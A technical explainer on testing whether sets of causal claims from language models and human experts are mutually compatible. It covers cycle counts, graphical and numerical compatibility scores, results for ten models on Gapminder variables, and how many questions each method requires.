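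Cycles are common when models answer pair by pair. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about every pair of variables in several published graphs and combined the answers. For a graph of 20 variables about heart disease in newborns, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers contained more than 3,000 cycles and GPT-4's more than 10,000. Human annotators with no training in causality also produced cycles, averaging three on a graph of seven variables.

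These cycle counts exaggerate the number of errors. If each of 20 variables affects all the later ones, reversing just the arrow from the first to the last creates 262,143 cycles, because every indirect route from the first to the last now forms a cycle with the reversed arrow. Counting how many claims would have to change to remove the cycles is more informative.

### Self-compatibility

Testing causal claims against each other in this way comes from work on causal discovery algorithms such as PC. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) wanted to evaluate these algorithms on real data, where the true graph is usually unknown. They ran an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and called it self-compatible if the resulting graphs could all be parts of one larger graph.

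In one constructed case, the PC algorithm infers that X causes Y when the data include a variable Z₁, and that Y causes X when they include Z₂ instead. At least one of these conclusions is wrong, and more data wouldn't help, because the error comes from a coincidence in the true probabilities that the algorithm's assumptions rule out.

On 100 simulated datasets, less compatible results tended to contain more errors, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When Faller and colleagues used their score to choose between two settings of an algorithm, it picked the better one, or an equally good one, for 72% of the datasets. The score is therefore useful, but it still picked the worse setting for 28% of them. *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (Schkoda, Faller and colleagues, 2025) develops a related test, which checks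 a causal model on a pair of variables that never appeared together in the data given to the algorithm.

### Three conditions for a compatible set

Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, applied the idea to claims from human experts and language models. (Janzing also worked on the earlier paper.) For each pair of variables, someone states whether one affects the other, in which direction, and whether the two are confounded. The set is compatible if a single causal graph, possibly with additional variables, could make all the statements true. Jahn and Janzing proved that a set is compatible exactly when it meets three conditions:

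- **There are no cycles.**
- **Indirect causes count as causes.** If food affects health and health affects life expectancy, the set must also say that food affects life expectancy.
- **Implied confounding must be stated.** If poverty affects both food and crime, the set must say that food and crime are confounded, whether or not food also affects crime.

The rule about indirect causes assumes that effects never cancel exactly. If having more doctors increases opioid prescriptions by one route and reduces them by the same amount by another, a model would be correct to answer that there is no overall effect, even though that answer breaks the rule.

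Under the same rule, some edges that look false are correct. In an example from Vashishtha and colleagues, smoking damages the lungs, and the damage causes respiratory disease. Asked only about smoking and respiratory disease, even a perfect expert would say that smoking causes the disease. This would be a mistake only if the question were about direct causes, as it was in Kumar and colleagues' study. The general question in the Stony Brook template doesn't mention directness, so an analyst who collects its answers still has to work out which arrows to draw.

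The incompatibility score is the smallest number of arrows and statements of confounding that one must add or delete to make the set compatible. The loop of health, income and food, with no confounding stated, has a score of 2, because deleting two of its arrows makes it compatible. Deleting only one arrow leaves a chain A → B → C, which then needs an arrow from A to C and a statement of confounding between B and C, because A affects both, for a total of three changes.

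The repair with the fewest changes may not be the correct one. If the model's only error was to reverse one arrow, the correct repair takes three changes, and the score does not identify which arrow is reversed.

Computing the score exactly is impractical for large, badly conflicting sets, so Jahn and Janzing use an approximation that first removes cycles, then repairs indirect causes, then confounding. The result is never lower than the true score, so a result of zero means the true score is also zero. When they planted errors in correct sets of claims, the score rose with the number of errors, though it overstated the number in large, dense graphs.

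### Effects that don't add up

The numerical version uses the claimed size of each effect and the observed correlations. All variables are on a common scale, so an effect of 0.5 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the outcome by half a standard deviation. If a claimed effect is smaller than the correlation, the rest must come from confounding.

Suppose X, Y and Z all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, and a model claims that X affects Y by 0.5, X affects Z by 0.5, and Y affects Z by 0.5. Pair by pair, this looks perfect, since each effect accounts for the whole correlation. Jahn and Janzing then work out the joint model that the three claims imply:

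1. X affects Z through Y by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The claimed total effect is 0.5, so the direct effect of X on Z must be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.
2. Y and Z are correlated because Y affects Z (0.5) and because X affects both (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125). The joint model therefore predicts a correlation of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625.
3. The observed correlation is 0.5, so hidden confounding must contribute 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125.

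The claims can all be true only if a hidden influence pushes Y and Z in opposite directions by exactly enough to hide X's contribution. That is possible but would be a strange coincidence. Jahn and Janzing proved that any complete set of numerical claims without cycles fits exactly one joint linear model, so such claims can be implausible together but never strictly contradictory.

Their test of plausibility is that the joint model shouldn't need more hidden confounding than the separate pairs do. Adding variables should help to explain correlations, because some of what looked like hidden confounding turns out to come from variables in the table. The compatibility score is

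score = sum over all pairs of [(correlation unexplained by the pair's own claim)² − (correlation unexplained by the joint model)²]

In the example, the score is 0 − 0.125², or about −0.016. A negative score is evidence against the claims. If the language model had claimed an effect of one third for Y on Z, the joint model would have needed no hidden confounding, and the score would have been +0.028.

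A model that repeats the correlations as causal effects can never get a positive score, because its claims leave nothing unexplained in any pair. The test is therefore well suited to models that mistake association for causation.

True claims can fail too. Let *B* be the part of a pair's correlation that comes from common causes in the table, and *H* the part that comes from hidden confounding. If the claims are true, the pair adds (*B* + *H*)² − *H*² = *B*² + 2*BH* to the score. This amount is negative when *H* has the opposite sign to *B* and is more than half as large. Jahn and Janzing proved that true claims have a positive score on average over randomly generated causal models if, among other conditions, positive and negative effects balance out. In their simulations, most sets of true claims had positive scores, and the share fell as they added errors.

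### What ten language models claimed

Jahn and Janzing tested ten models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to small open-weight ones, on seven variables from Gapminder, a collection of statistics about countries. The variables were population density, literacy, daily income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. For the numerical test, each model received the correlations, put the variables in causal order, and then estimated the effect for each of the 21 pairs. Fixing the order first ruled out cycles.

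Many models had negative scores when averaged over 15 runs, though more capable models tended to do better. Randomly generated effects with about the same spread as the models' estimates had a positive average score. Many models therefore did worse than random numbers, and a positive score is weak evidence for anything.

Some models' answers may have stayed too close to the correlations in the prompt, despite its instruction not to assume away confounding. Income correlates with happiness at 0.745 and with life expectancy at 0.424, and happiness correlates with life expectancy at 0.737. If all three were causal effects, income's effect on life expectancy through happiness alone would be 0.745 × 0.737 = 0.55. Income would then have to shorten lives directly, with an effect of about −0.13, for the total to be 0.424.

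The link between capability and score may depend on the variables. In a January 2026 draft, Jahn and Janzing used a different set of five variables, including fertility and child mortality, and a small Gemma model from Google scored highest.

For the graphical test, each model went through the pairs of variables ten times, stating the direction of any effect and whether there was confounding. The pairs came in random order, with no causal order fixed beforehand. Only one of the resulting sets of answers was fully compatible, and it connected every pair. Such a set automatically satisfies the rules about indirect causes and implied confounding, so it only has to avoid cycles. Gemma 3 27B connected all or nearly all pairs in every run, even though the prompt asked for caution about confounding.

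Jahn and Janzing therefore repeated the comparison with only the sets that used at most two thirds of the possible connections. More capable models again tended to do better. The best of these sets came from a Claude Opus model and needed four changes. It contained 11 arrows and stated confounding for 14 of the 21 pairs.

### Passing by saying too much or too little

Faller and colleagues had already described an extreme case, an algorithm that sorts variables by an irrelevant statistic, draws an arrow from each variable to all later ones, and adds possible confounding everywhere. Its results on different subsets are always compatible, though it has learned nothing about causes. At the other extreme, a model whose answers rule out every effect and all confounding also passes the graphical test. In the numerical test, answering that every effect is zero gives a score of exactly zero.

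Jahn and Janzing conclude that compatibility alone is not enough to judge a set of claims. A useful set must also be informative, meaning that evidence could show it to be wrong. "Food affects crime, and nothing confounds them" is more informative than "food affects crime, and something may also confound them", because more observations would count against it. A model that hedges every claim makes its claims more compatible but less informative, so compatibility scores can be compared fairly only between sets that are about equally informative.

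If the test's assumptions hold, an incompatible set must contain at least one false statement, and a negative numerical score makes errors likely. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a compatible set may be entirely false. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch et al., 2025) scores models separately on whether their answers about combined effects are correct and whether those answers agree with each other. On a math word problem with known effects, errors grew with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except OpenAI's o1. Some incompatible sets may therefore arise because a model combines effects incorrectly, even when it has each effect right.

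### Compared with a polarity check

The doubtful claim that bad food causes crime shows how the tests differ. Suppose poverty explains the whole association between the two. If poverty has a correlation of 0.5 with each, then bad food and crime have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose also that a model gets both effects of poverty right but wrongly claims that bad food causes crime.

If a learned association produces the false claim, the model may repeat it in every polarity and pass the ten-question check. The claim also passes the graphical test, as long as the model's answers include confounding between food and crime, because the extra arrow creates no cycle and requires no further claims.

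The numerical test can catch it if the claimed effect is above about 0.14. A claimed effect of 0.25, copied from the correlation, gives a score of −0.035, so the set fails. A claimed effect of 0.1 gives a score of +0.017, so the set passes. Without a column for poverty, the test would have much less information to use.

| | Polarity check | Graphical test | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can catch | Conflicting answers about one pair | Cycles, missing indirect causes, unstated confounding | Effect sizes that fit the correlations only with implausible hidden confounding |
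| What it misses | Conflicts among three or more variables | Wrong signs, and false claims that fit together | False claims that fit the correlations well enough |
| Data needed | None | None | Correlations among all the variables |

The polarity check also covers whether an effect is positive or negative, which the graphical test ignores. A model could claim that A raises B, B raises C and A lowers C without failing either test. *An Agentic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Programming* (2026) describes a task that applies both kinds of constraint to texts about processes. If more rain has an effect, less rain must have the opposite effect, and if A increases B and B increases C, then A must increase C. The rule about chains is too strict for county data, where A might also lower C by another route, but if a model's claims broke the rule, that would still be a good reason to ask the model about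 that route.

### The number of questions

A polarity check of one edge takes ten questions, however many variables the table has. A compatibility test requires a claim about every pair of variables. A table with *n* variables has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly with the square of *n*. For the nine-variable table that Sng and colleagues used, a polarity check of all 18 edges takes 180 questions, and asking once about every pair takes 36. The compatibility test takes fewer questions unless the analyst doubts only a few edges.

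| Method | 7 variables | 20 variables | 221 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question for each pair | 21 | 190 | 24,310 |
| Ten questions for each pair | 210 | 1,900 | 243,100 |
| One question for each group of three | 35 | 1,140 | 1,774,630 |
| One question for each variable, plus one to start | 8 | 21 | 222 |

Vashishtha and colleagues proposed the questions about groups of three. The model must give an answer without cycles for each group, and a majority vote across the groups containing a pair decides that pair's direction. Human annotators produced no cycles with this method. The language models' final graphs had none either, but a program had removed any that remained, so this result is less impressive.

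Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, devised the method in the table that asks the fewest questions. They first ask which variables have no causes among the others, then ask what each variable affects, one at a time. GPT-4 often proposed arrows that would have closed a loop, and the program left these out. So when two answers conflict, the earlier one stays in the graph even if it is false. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) describes this commitment to each step as a trade-off for asking fewer questions. An analyst using the method to check claims should at least keep a list of the arrows that the program rejected.
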